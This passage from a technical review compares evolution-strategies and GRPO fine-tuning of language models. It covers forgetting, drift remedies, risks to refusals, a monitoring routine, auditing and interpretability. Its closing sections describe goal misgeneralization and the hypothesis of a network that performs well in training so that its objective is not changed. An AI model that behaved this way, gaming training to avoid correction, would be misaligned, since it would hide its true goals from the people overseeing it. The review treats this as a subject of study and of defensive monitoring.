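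*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* measured how much each stage of training changed the model's outputs on all four tasks. Training on maths with ES gave a median divergence of 0.080 on maths and 0.313 on chemistry, so the outputs changed more on chemistry than on the task being trained. Under GRPO, the medians were 0.009 on maths and 0.010 on chemistry. Averaged over all stages, the divergence on other tasks was 53% of the divergence on the trained task under ES and 23% under GRPO.

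Results varied widely between the runs behind these averages. The 53% for ES has a standard deviation of 41 points across three runs. GRPO could also greatly change the model's behavior on other tasks. In one of its three runs, training on chemistry produced a divergence of 4.4 on reading comprehension, while the median was 0.04.

### Large updates, overfitting or random drift

The size of ES updates, which Abdi and colleagues blame for forgetting, can't explain it on its own. In Schweighofer and colleagues' Countdown experiments, ES with 256 copies preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, though it still moved the weights more than ten times as far.

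*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* suggests that the model in Abdi's experiment had overfitted to its 200 training puzzles. In the paper's own results, ES training on grade-school maths produced updates with large norms but changed the three models' average accuracy on five other tasks by only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points, measured with one answer per problem.

However, Schweighofer and colleagues also saw no pronounced forgetting after training on only 200 grade-school maths problems, so the choice of task could explain the difference just as well as overfitting. They also found that larger populations greatly reduced forgetting with the same 200 Countdown puzzles. A larger population makes the update follow the training score more accurately, which reduces the random walk but should not prevent overfitting.

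Random drift is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't explain why Countdown would do more harm than grade-school maths, since the formula predicts the same distance for every task. Solving word problems may use many of the same weights as other language tasks, so the reward would hold those weights in place, while Countdown may leave more of them free to drift. Nobody seems to have tested this.

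### Stopping early and using more copies

Since the squared distance is proportional to the number of rounds, the simplest remedy is to stop sooner. When Hoy's group used 300 rounds per task instead of 100, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply as training went on. Stopping at 100 rounds also saves two thirds of the computation, but the model may not have finished learning. On chemistry alone, it reached 68.1% after 100 rounds and 76.5% after 300. For a run like Abdi's, where Countdown accuracy had levelled off by round 200, stopping then would have sacrificed almost no accuracy on that task.

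A larger population reduces the drift without shortening the run. Schweighofer and colleagues compared three population sizes by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown for 500 rounds. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in the last column. It also includes two versions of Anchored Weight Decay, which pulls the weights back towards their original values.

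| Method | Countdown | Grade-school maths | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro | Average of six earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 copies | +45.3 | −9.5 | −8.2 | −6.5 | −5.2 ± 4.7 |
| ES, 128 copies | +48.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −0.6 ± 1.9 |
| ES, 256 copies | +48.4 | −4.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 ± 1.8 |
| ES, 30 copies, proportional pull | +43.8 | −2.5 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.0 ± 2.4 |
| ES, 30 copies, constant pull | +44.3 | −0.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 | −0.9 ± 0.6 |
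| GRPO | +46.9 | +0.5 | +1.1 | −2.3 | +0.5 ± 0.9 |

Using 128 copies takes about 4.3 times as many evaluations as using 30. With the standard 30 copies, a run took around four hours on eight H200 GPUs, so 128 copies would take about 17 hours if the time grows in proportion. A GRPO run took around 20 hours on the same machine. A trainer with enough compute for GRPO therefore probably has enough to use a population that avoids most of the forgetting.

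The formula implies that lowering the learning rate should have a similar effect, though the experiments above didn't test this. If a trainer divides α by four and runs four times as many rounds, the useful steps add up to about the same distance, but α²T and the squared drift both fall to a quarter. This takes as much compute as using four times as many copies.

### Anchored Weight Decay

Schweighofer and colleagues adapted ordinary weight decay so that it shrinks the difference from the original weights θ₀ instead of the weights themselves. In the proportional version, the trainer makes the usual ES update and then applies

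θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. They used α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, so each round removes 0.5% of the distance between every weight and its original value. The constant version moves each weight a fixed amount, αλ, towards its original value, or all the way back if it is closer than that. For this version they used λ = 0.01.

The proportional pull removes 0.5% of the distance each round, which is about 1% of the squared distance. The drift therefore stops growing when 1% of the squared distance equals what one round adds, which is the level that ordinary ES reaches after about 100 rounds. By the same formula, 500 rounds with 128 copies produce as much drift as 117 rounds with 30. These estimates agree with the experiment, in which the proportional pull and the population of 128 ended with similar update norms.

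The pull also acts on useful changes, so gains on the new task, Countdown, were 1.0 to 1.5 points lower than without it. The average loss on earlier tasks fell from 5.2 points to about 1, although scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, still dropped by 2.6 to 3.5 points. Three runs are few for losses that vary this much, but both versions of the pull also reduced the average loss in the three other combinations of model and task that the group tried, without retuning λ. For example, when a Llama model learned Countdown, its average loss fell from 4.4 points to 1.8 with the constant pull and 0.7 with the proportional one.

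Anchored Weight Decay doesn't require the model to generate extra answers. The trainer keeps a copy of the original weights in ordinary memory and sends it to the GPU one layer at a time, which lengthened the runs by 1 to 2%. To choose λ, the group suggests starting with a high value and lowering it until the model learns the new task as well as it does without the pull toward its original weights.

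### Refusals and other safety training

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making weapons. A model can lose these refusals without reward hacking, although Qiu and colleagues expect resistance to reward hacking to protect them. If the fitness score measures only performance on arithmetic puzzles, nothing in it stops the weights behind refusals from changing. Averaging over noisy copies doesn't prevent this, because it favours weights that are robust on the scored task, whatever their effect on other behaviour.

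As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of refusals or harmful answers after ES fine-tuning. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the effect on safety and alignment to future work, and they did not test whether Anchored Weight Decay preserves either. A first test would take little work, since Abdi and colleagues have released their trained models and anyone could run them on a standard set of harmful requests. The test should also include GRPO models trained on the same task, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

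Until then, the closest evidence comes from adding random noise to a model's weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved four open models in random directions and gave them 80 harmful requests. Refusals held up within a certain distance, a region they call a safety basin, and then collapsed abruptly, while general ability declined gradually. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, also found such basins, and larger models tolerated larger random changes. In their experiments, fine-tuning intended to do harm moved models in nearly the worst possible direction, where abilities break down after much smaller changes.

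Peng's group explored distances of up to half the length of each layer's weights. The ES runs in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* moved the weights by 1.9 to 4.2% of their length, so a single run may well stay inside the basin. But the basin's width differs between models, and repeated training would move a model further. Going from 4.2% to 10% would take about 5.7 times as many rounds.

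A more recent experiment found gradual damage instead of a sudden collapse. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, according to two automatic judges, and the average accuracy on 11 general tests.

| Noise in the weights | Harmful answers, HarmBench judge | Harmful answers, Llama Guard 3 | General accuracy |
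|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 8.3 | 67.8 |
| Lowest level | 14.7 | 11.0 | 64.9 |
| Middle level | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.3 |
| Highest level | 16.7 | 22.3 | 59.9 |

These noise levels don't translate directly into ES update norms, but we can roughly compare the two by the loss of general accuracy. At the lowest noise level, the model lost 2.9 points of general accuracy, and harmful answers rose by 3 to 4 points. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, the model lost 3.7 points on MMLU after ES training. A run of that length could plausibly increase harmful answers by a similar amount, but this is only a guess because the models and tests differ.

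Methods like ES might also strengthen refusals when safety is part of the objective. Liu and colleagues first gave the model ordinary gradient-based safety training, then made ten updates using the difference in loss between mirrored perturbations. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, the HarmBench judge classified 6.7% of answers as harmful with the extra updates and 9.0% without them. The updates made almost no difference when they added noise to the weights instead. A trainer might therefore be able to protect refusals by mixing harmful requests into the ES batch and rewarding the model for refusing, but this still needs to be confirmed with an ES run on a large model.

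### A monitoring routine

Before training, the trainer should score the original model on everything that will be measured later. The trainer can also use the random-walk formula to estimate the damage. This involves making three to five copies of the original model and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of α√(T/N) to their weights. For α = 0.0005, 500 rounds and a population of 30, the standard deviation is about 0.002. The trainer then scores the noisy copies on the earlier abilities and on harmful requests. If they do badly, the planned run needs a larger population, fewer rounds, a lower learning rate or an anchor. This estimate covers only the random drift, so it can't replace checks during the run.

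The squared distance grows by the same amount in every round, so evenly spaced checks make sense. The limits in the table are starting points, to be tightened for abilities that matter more.

| What to measure | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| The new task, on problems outside the training set | Every 50 rounds | Stop when two checks in a row show no improvement |
| At least three earlier abilities, unlike one another and unlike the new task | Every 50 rounds | Stop when the same ability is more than 2 points below the original model at two checks in a row |
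| Harmful requests, counting both refusals and harmful answers | Every 50 rounds, and again before release | Stop at the first clear rise in harmful answers and return to an earlier version |
| KL divergence from the original model, on ordinary prompts unrelated to the new task | Every 50 rounds | Read the answers if it jumps |
| Update norm | Every 50 rounds | Check the code if it is far from α√(Td/N), unless the run uses an anchor |

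With 2,000 questions per ability, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a smaller test would often miss a two-point loss. Testing five abilities this way requires 10,000 answers. Fifty rounds of training, with 30 copies each answering 200 problems per round, require 300,000, so the tests add only about 3% to the total number of answers.

Tests with harmful requests need to measure both how often the model complies and how often its answers are harmful, because a model can comply with a request and still give a harmless answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers often became less common during fine-tuning while compliance went up. The trainer needs roughly 430 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%.

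When an ability seems to have dropped, it is worth reading some of the model's answers before stopping the run, because only their format may have changed. If the loss is real, the trainer should return to the last good version rather than wait for the ability to recover.

A model that learns several tasks in turn needs to be compared with the original model after each task, not just with the version before that task. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, no single stage of ES training lowered the MMLU score by more than 1.6 points, but the total loss reached 3.7 points. A limit of two points per stage would never have stopped the run.

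## Inspecting a model trained without gradients

Some people expect ES to produce systems that are harder to understand than those trained by backpropagation. This could be true of the training record, the weight changes or the finished network, and the evidence differs for each.

### The training record

An auditor can rebuild every copy and every update in an ES run from a small log, the settings and the original weights. The log needs only the seeds and scores from each round, so 500 rounds with 30 copies fit into 120 kilobytes at four bytes per number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), which introduced the optimiser MeZO, reports that one seed and 20,000 two-byte numbers are enough to reconstruct a 20,000-step run on a 66-billion-parameter model. They take up less than 0.1 megabytes, compared with 38 megabytes for a LoRA adapter.

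The auditor has to repeat the original arithmetic exactly, including its rounding errors. With three significant figures, 0.998 + 0.00349 rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.00349 then gives 0.997, not 0.998. Qiu and colleagues' program adds noise to the weights and later subtracts it, so testing a copy can leave small rounding errors in the weights. Only the main process's weights carry over to the next round, so the log should also show which seeds that process handled.

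*ZOCheck* (2026) examines this problem in runs similar to MeZO's. Applying only the idealised updates gives slightly different weights at each step, and these differences can add up over a long run and change the course of training. Reconstructing the weights exactly requires replaying every step in order, which takes longer the further the run has gone. Saving the full weights every 50 rounds or so would shorten the replay.

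Because Qiu's group uses greedy decoding, an auditor with the same software and hardware can also regenerate the copies' answers, even if nobody saved them. What the log lacks is an explanation of why a copy scored well. If the trainer saves each copy's reward on each problem, the auditor can at least split an update into one part per problem. With z-scores, the part that comes from problem j is

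(α / NBs) Σ (r_ij − r̄_j) ε_i

Here r_ij is copy i's reward on problem j, r̄_j is the average reward on that problem, B is the number of problems, s is the standard deviation of the copies' fitness scores, and the sum runs over the N copies. A problem that every copy gets right, or every copy gets wrong, contributes nothing. An auditor who finds a mislabelled problem can use the formula to calculate how it moved the weights, but most of that movement will be random, as it is for the whole update. The update can't be split by problem in this way if the scores are ranked.

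The log and this formula describe only whole answers, not individual tokens. GRPO also doesn't distinguish between tokens, because it gives every token in an answer the same credit. If one slip in a 500-token answer makes the result wrong, all 500 tokens count as equally bad. PPO's value model does estimate credit for each token, but its estimates can be wrong. ES differs more from policy gradient methods in games and robotics, where those methods store the reward for every step.

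| What an auditor might ask | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers earned a reward? | Rebuild the copies and run them again | Look up the sampled answers, if the trainer saved them |
| Which token earned it? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Which tokens did an update aim to make more likely? | Not recorded, because the update has no target tokens | All the tokens of the above-average answers |
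| What were the weights after a given round? | Replay the seeds and scores | Load saved weights, or repeat every backward pass with the same answers and optimiser settings |

To see what training was selecting, it makes more sense for an auditor to compare the main model before and after an update than to look at the best copy in each round. Dailey and colleagues found that a model can keep improving while all its copies are worse than it is, so there may be no successful copy to look at.

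### What the weight changes reveal

After fine-tuning, an inspector can subtract the original weights from the new ones and study the difference. For a model trained on four tasks in turn, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports the share of weights that changed by no more than 0.00001. It also reports the stable rank of the difference, which measures roughly how many independent directions the changes to a weight matrix use.

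| After training on | Nearly unchanged weights, ES | Nearly unchanged weights, GRPO | Stable rank, ES | Stable rank, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 3.8% | 88.0% | 1,100 | 60 |
| Maths | 2.9% | 88.0% | 1,090 | 70 |
| Chemistry | 2.4% | 87.7% | 1,084 | 89 |
| Reading comprehension | 2.1% | 87.7% | 1,078 | 103 |

Abdi and colleagues found a similar contrast in a smaller model. Using a stricter threshold of 0.000001, they found that GRPO left about 95% of the weights nearly unchanged, while ES changed most of the weights. The ES changes were sparsest in the normalisation layers, which contain very few of the model's weights.

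The contrast in the table is partly due to using one threshold for both methods. GRPO's changes are much smaller than ES's overall, with a typical size of about 0.000016 per weight after the first task. If changes of that size had followed a bell curve across the whole model, 47% of weights would still have counted as nearly unchanged. The measured figure of 88% shows that GRPO does concentrate its changes, but less than the comparison with ES suggests. The other 12% of the model's four billion weights is still 480 million, which is too many for an inspector to examine individually.

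The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of the squared strengths of all its directions, divided by the squared strength of the strongest one. Ten equally strong directions give a stable rank of 10. If one direction is ten times as strong as each of the other nine, the stable rank is 1.09. An inspector often starts with the strongest direction, hoping that it explains much of the change. That direction accounts for 1.7% of the squared size of the change at a stable rank of 60, and 0.09% at 1,100. Pure noise in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has a stable rank of about 1,024, so the ES figures are in the range that noise alone would produce.

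Moving a model in the ES direction affects other tasks much as moving it in a random direction does, so an inspector needs a control. An easy way to make one is to add random noise to the original model, equal in length to the ES update. If the noisy model shows the same change in behaviour as the trained one, the reward probably did not cause the change.

### Two solutions without a barrier between them

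ES and GRPO changed the model's weights in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Hoy's group nevertheless found good models between the two trained models by mixing their weights in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. Accuracy changed smoothly from one model to the other, and the mixtures often did as well as either model or better.

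This makes sense if most of the ES change has no effect on the tasks. Moving from the ES model towards the GRPO model then mainly removes noise, so accuracy changes little. The result doesn't prove that the two models solve the tasks the same way internally, because the group measured only accuracy.

Mixtures could still help an inspector. If the ES model shows an odd behavior that the GRPO model lacks, the inspector can test a series of mixtures to see where the behavior appears, without worrying that the models in between will be broken.

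### Do a few large changes carry the gain?

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) offers a possible way to shorten the search. It took models trained with ES and restored the original value of every weight that had changed by less than a set threshold. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until only a small share of the changes remained. A threshold of 0.0015 undoes between 77.6% and 93.0% of the changes, depending on the model. The paper concludes that a sparse subset of larger changes accounts for the gain.

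An inspector could use this to discard most of the difference before looking for patterns in the rest, but the remaining changes aren't necessarily the ones the reward selected. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the largest 7% of changes account for 37% of the squared distance from the original. If the changes were pure noise with a bell-curve distribution, the largest 7% would account for 35%, so the sizes alone are little evidence that the largest changes form a distinct group.

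Keeping the largest changes would preserve part of the gain even if the useful movement were spread evenly over all the weights. In that case, each weight's change is a large random part plus a tiny useful part, and it is slightly more likely to be large when the two have the same sign. By the same bell-curve calculation, the largest 7% of changes would hold about 35% of the useful movement, which might be enough for most of the accuracy. A good control would keep a random selection of changes with the same total length. If accuracy falls much further with the random selection than with the largest changes, size is a useful guide to what training did.

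The location of the largest changes may be more informative. Normalisation gains accounted for 72 of the 100 largest ES changes in a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 80 of the 100 largest in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Under GRPO, the 100 largest changes in the Llama model were all in the token embeddings, which turn each input token into a list of numbers, and those in the DeepSeek model were all in the output layer. This suggests that ES adapts a model by rescaling and rerouting its internal signals, whereas GRPO makes its largest changes where tokens enter or leave the model.

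Rounding complicates this reading. In the DeepSeek model, 144 weights tied for the largest ES change, at exactly 1/64. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so these weights may have moved by the smallest step available. If so, ranking weights by the size of their change would favour those with large values.

A more direct test is to restore one group of weights at a time to their original values and see whether the new ability disappears. The normalisation gains are a good group to start with because there are only about 175,000 of them in the Llama model. Repeating the training run with different seeds could also help. If four runs share the same useful change, averaging their differences from the original weights keeps that change and halves the length of the random part.

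### Methods that need gradients

Whether a network allows backpropagation depends on its layers, not on how it was trained. Training a transformer with ES doesn't change its architecture, so every interpretability method that works on the original model also works on the trained one, including methods that need gradients.

| Method | How it works | Needs gradients through the network? |
|---|---|---|
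| Saliency map | Measures how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input | Yes |
| Activation maximisation | Adjusts an artificial input until a chosen neuron responds strongly | Usually |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates how much each connection contributes to a behaviour | Yes |
| Activation patching | Replaces one component's output and runs the model again | No |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to read a fact from the network's internal signals | No |
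| Search for strong examples | Finds the recorded inputs that excite a neuron most | No |

The table matters for networks that only a method like ES can train directly. For example, Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train from scratch a small language model that calculates entirely in integers. In such a network, a tiny change to a signal usually has no effect because rounding removes it, and a slightly larger one causes a jump. The derivative is therefore zero or undefined, so an inspector can't use saliency maps, edge attribution patching, the usual form of activation maximisation, or the fast gradient-based searches for prompts that make a model misbehave.

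Most of these losses slow inspection but don't prevent it. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers use edge attribution patching to find circuits, the small sets of connections that produce a particular behaviour. The method uses gradients to estimate the importance of all the connections from a few passes through the network. Without gradients, the inspector can test the connections one at a time, but 10,000 connections take 10,000 runs. The inspector can also build a smooth approximation of the network and differentiate that, although any findings then need checking on the real one.

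Sarkar's integer model is also recurrent, meaning it passes a running summary from one token to the next. It has no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens, so methods that examine attention cannot be used on it. This is due to the architecture, and would also be true of a recurrent model trained with gradients.

A step without a derivative can make a network easier to understand. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) describes agents that rank patches of the screen by importance and discard all but the top few. Sorting and discarding are hard to combine with backpropagation, so the researchers trained the agents with CMA-ES. An observer can see which patches the agent kept, although the discarded patches can still affect its next action by changing the ranking.

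### Evidence from networks trained from scratch

The best direct evidence that ES produces less readable networks comes from *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) collected agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, mostly with the same convolutional layers. The algorithms were ES, a genetic algorithm, two policy gradient methods and three methods that learn the value of each action.

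The first layer of the gradient-trained networks sometimes contained recognisable edge detectors. The filters that ES and the genetic algorithm produced were less regular, even when the agents played about as well. All the networks received the current frame and the three before it, but only the gradient-trained ones gave more weight to the current frame.

The group also made films of the networks' activity during play. In an agent trained by Ape-X, a value-based method, they found a neuron that responded to submarines in Seaquest. They found no similarly specialised neuron in the ES or genetic-algorithm agents, whose activity seemed to be spread over more neurons.

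These findings fit the claim that ES networks are more opaque, but they rest mainly on looking at pictures of filters and activity. Failing to find a submarine neuron by eye doesn't show that the network has no readable representation of submarines, since a probe might find one spread over many neurons. The group also expected ES agents to be more robust to noise in their weights, but when they measured this, the two policy gradient methods did better. On the simulated humanoid, however, ES networks were the most robust, so robustness may depend on the task.

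The ES agents also behaved in fairly familiar ways. The group trained a classifier to predict from a single frame which algorithm was playing. In Seaquest, it often confused ES with the genetic algorithm and A2C, a policy gradient method, because all three tended to settle on the same mediocre strategy.

Other experiments seem to suggest the opposite, that evolution makes networks easier to read. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so an inspector can also display every neuron's output as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

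The two networks produced the same image in very different ways. The Picbreeder network built it from parts that each did one sensible job. The gradient-trained network split the information for a single concept between disconnected parts and mixed unrelated features together. Varying individual weights tended to change the picture in more meaningful ways in the Picbreeder network than in the gradient-trained one.

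Picbreeder's tidy representations may come from its open-ended search and not from the absence of gradients, so they aren't evidence in favour of ES. Picbreeder's algorithm added neurons and connections as it ran, and its users had no fixed target picture. ES adjusts the weights of a fixed network to maximise one score, and Kumar and colleagues expect the same disorder to appear in evolutionary algorithms that pursue a single fixed objective. *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026), a follow-up, notes that researchers still don't understand in detail how either kind of representation works. It also describes another possible route to tidiness, which is to train a network to do its task while keeping its representations easy for a second network to compress.

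### Language models and their written reasoning

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an interpretability study of a language model fine-tuned with ES, beyond measurements of how its weights changed. The Atari results are a poor substitute because those networks started from random weights. A fine-tuned model starts with features learned in earlier training with gradients, and many of them may remain. Researchers could check by applying probes that work on the original model to versions fine-tuned with ES and GRPO. If the probes fail only on the ES version, ES has made existing knowledge about the model less useful.

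There also seems to be no study of whether ES keeps a model's written reasoning readable, or whether that reasoning still matches how the model reaches its answers. When the reward depends only on the final answer, neither ES nor GRPO directly encourages the model to keep its steps readable. In Qiu and colleagues' conciseness experiment, some GRPO runs produced nonsense symbols and no ES run did, but the experiment tested short answers, not reasoning.

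*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that GRPO made a model's choice of tokens much less varied, while ES left it largely unchanged. This doesn't show which model's reasoning is easier to read, because how varied text is doesn't determine how clear it is. As a first test, researchers could ask people to follow the reasoning of both kinds of model. They could then change a step in the reasoning and see whether the final answer changes.

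### What a score can't tell us about goals

Even a complete record of training is not enough to determine what a policy has learned to pursue. Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A policy that seeks the coin will get the same score as one that runs to the right. ES uses only the score, so it does not favor either policy. A policy gradient method also uses the actions, but both policies take the same ones.

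When two policies earn the same reward, which one emerges depends on which the search reaches more easily, and that could differ between ES and gradient-based training. With a large noise scale, for example, ES should favour the policy that works across a wider range of weights, which could be either one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers the case in which training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one used in training and still lead to good scores on every training example. In the most worrying case, the network understands that it is being trained and performs well so that training won't change its objective. The paper gives reasons why this might happen but reports no experiments showing it.

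Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This shows that a policy gradient method can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong thing. It doesn't show that the agent plans or represents a goal internally, since a simple habit of running right would produce the same behavior.

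### Is biological evolution a fair model?

Hubinger's group uses evolution to argue that training for one thing can produce minds that want another. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and status and who use contraception.

Quintin Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution and training work at different levels. Evolution acts on the genome, which shapes the brain's initial structure and how it learns. People then acquire most of their knowledge and many of their values during their lives, and evolution can't correct these directly. Training adjusts the network's own weights, so it can act much more directly on what the network has learned.

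This weakens the evidence that human history provides about training, but it doesn't solve the coin problem, which requires only that two policies get the same score, however the search changes them. Evolution is therefore a better example of how a mismatch can arise than a guide to how often training will cause one.

ES changes the weights directly, as gradient training does, so in this respect it is no more like evolution, despite its name. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that randomly mutating a network's weights and accepting or rejecting the result is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise when the mutations are very small. Their simulations showed a similar correspondence for mutations of ordinary size. ES is even closer to gradient descent because it averages its perturbations to estimate a slope.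 Dailey and colleagues' results also show that ES does not depend on the survival of fitter offspring.

Pope's objection has less force when ES trains how a network learns, because the comparison with biology is then stronger. Sarkar and colleagues mention meta-learning, in which an outer search improves a learning process, among the areas where researchers have applied evolution. The outer search sets the network's starting point or learning rule, and the network then acquires some of its behaviour afterwards, much as a person does after birth.

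The coin test is the most direct check for an ordinary ES run. An auditor can extend it by using the training log to rebuild copies from the last few rounds that scored equally well, then running them all on levels where the coin has moved. If some copies fetch the coin and others run past it, the training score does not determine which of the two the policy will do.
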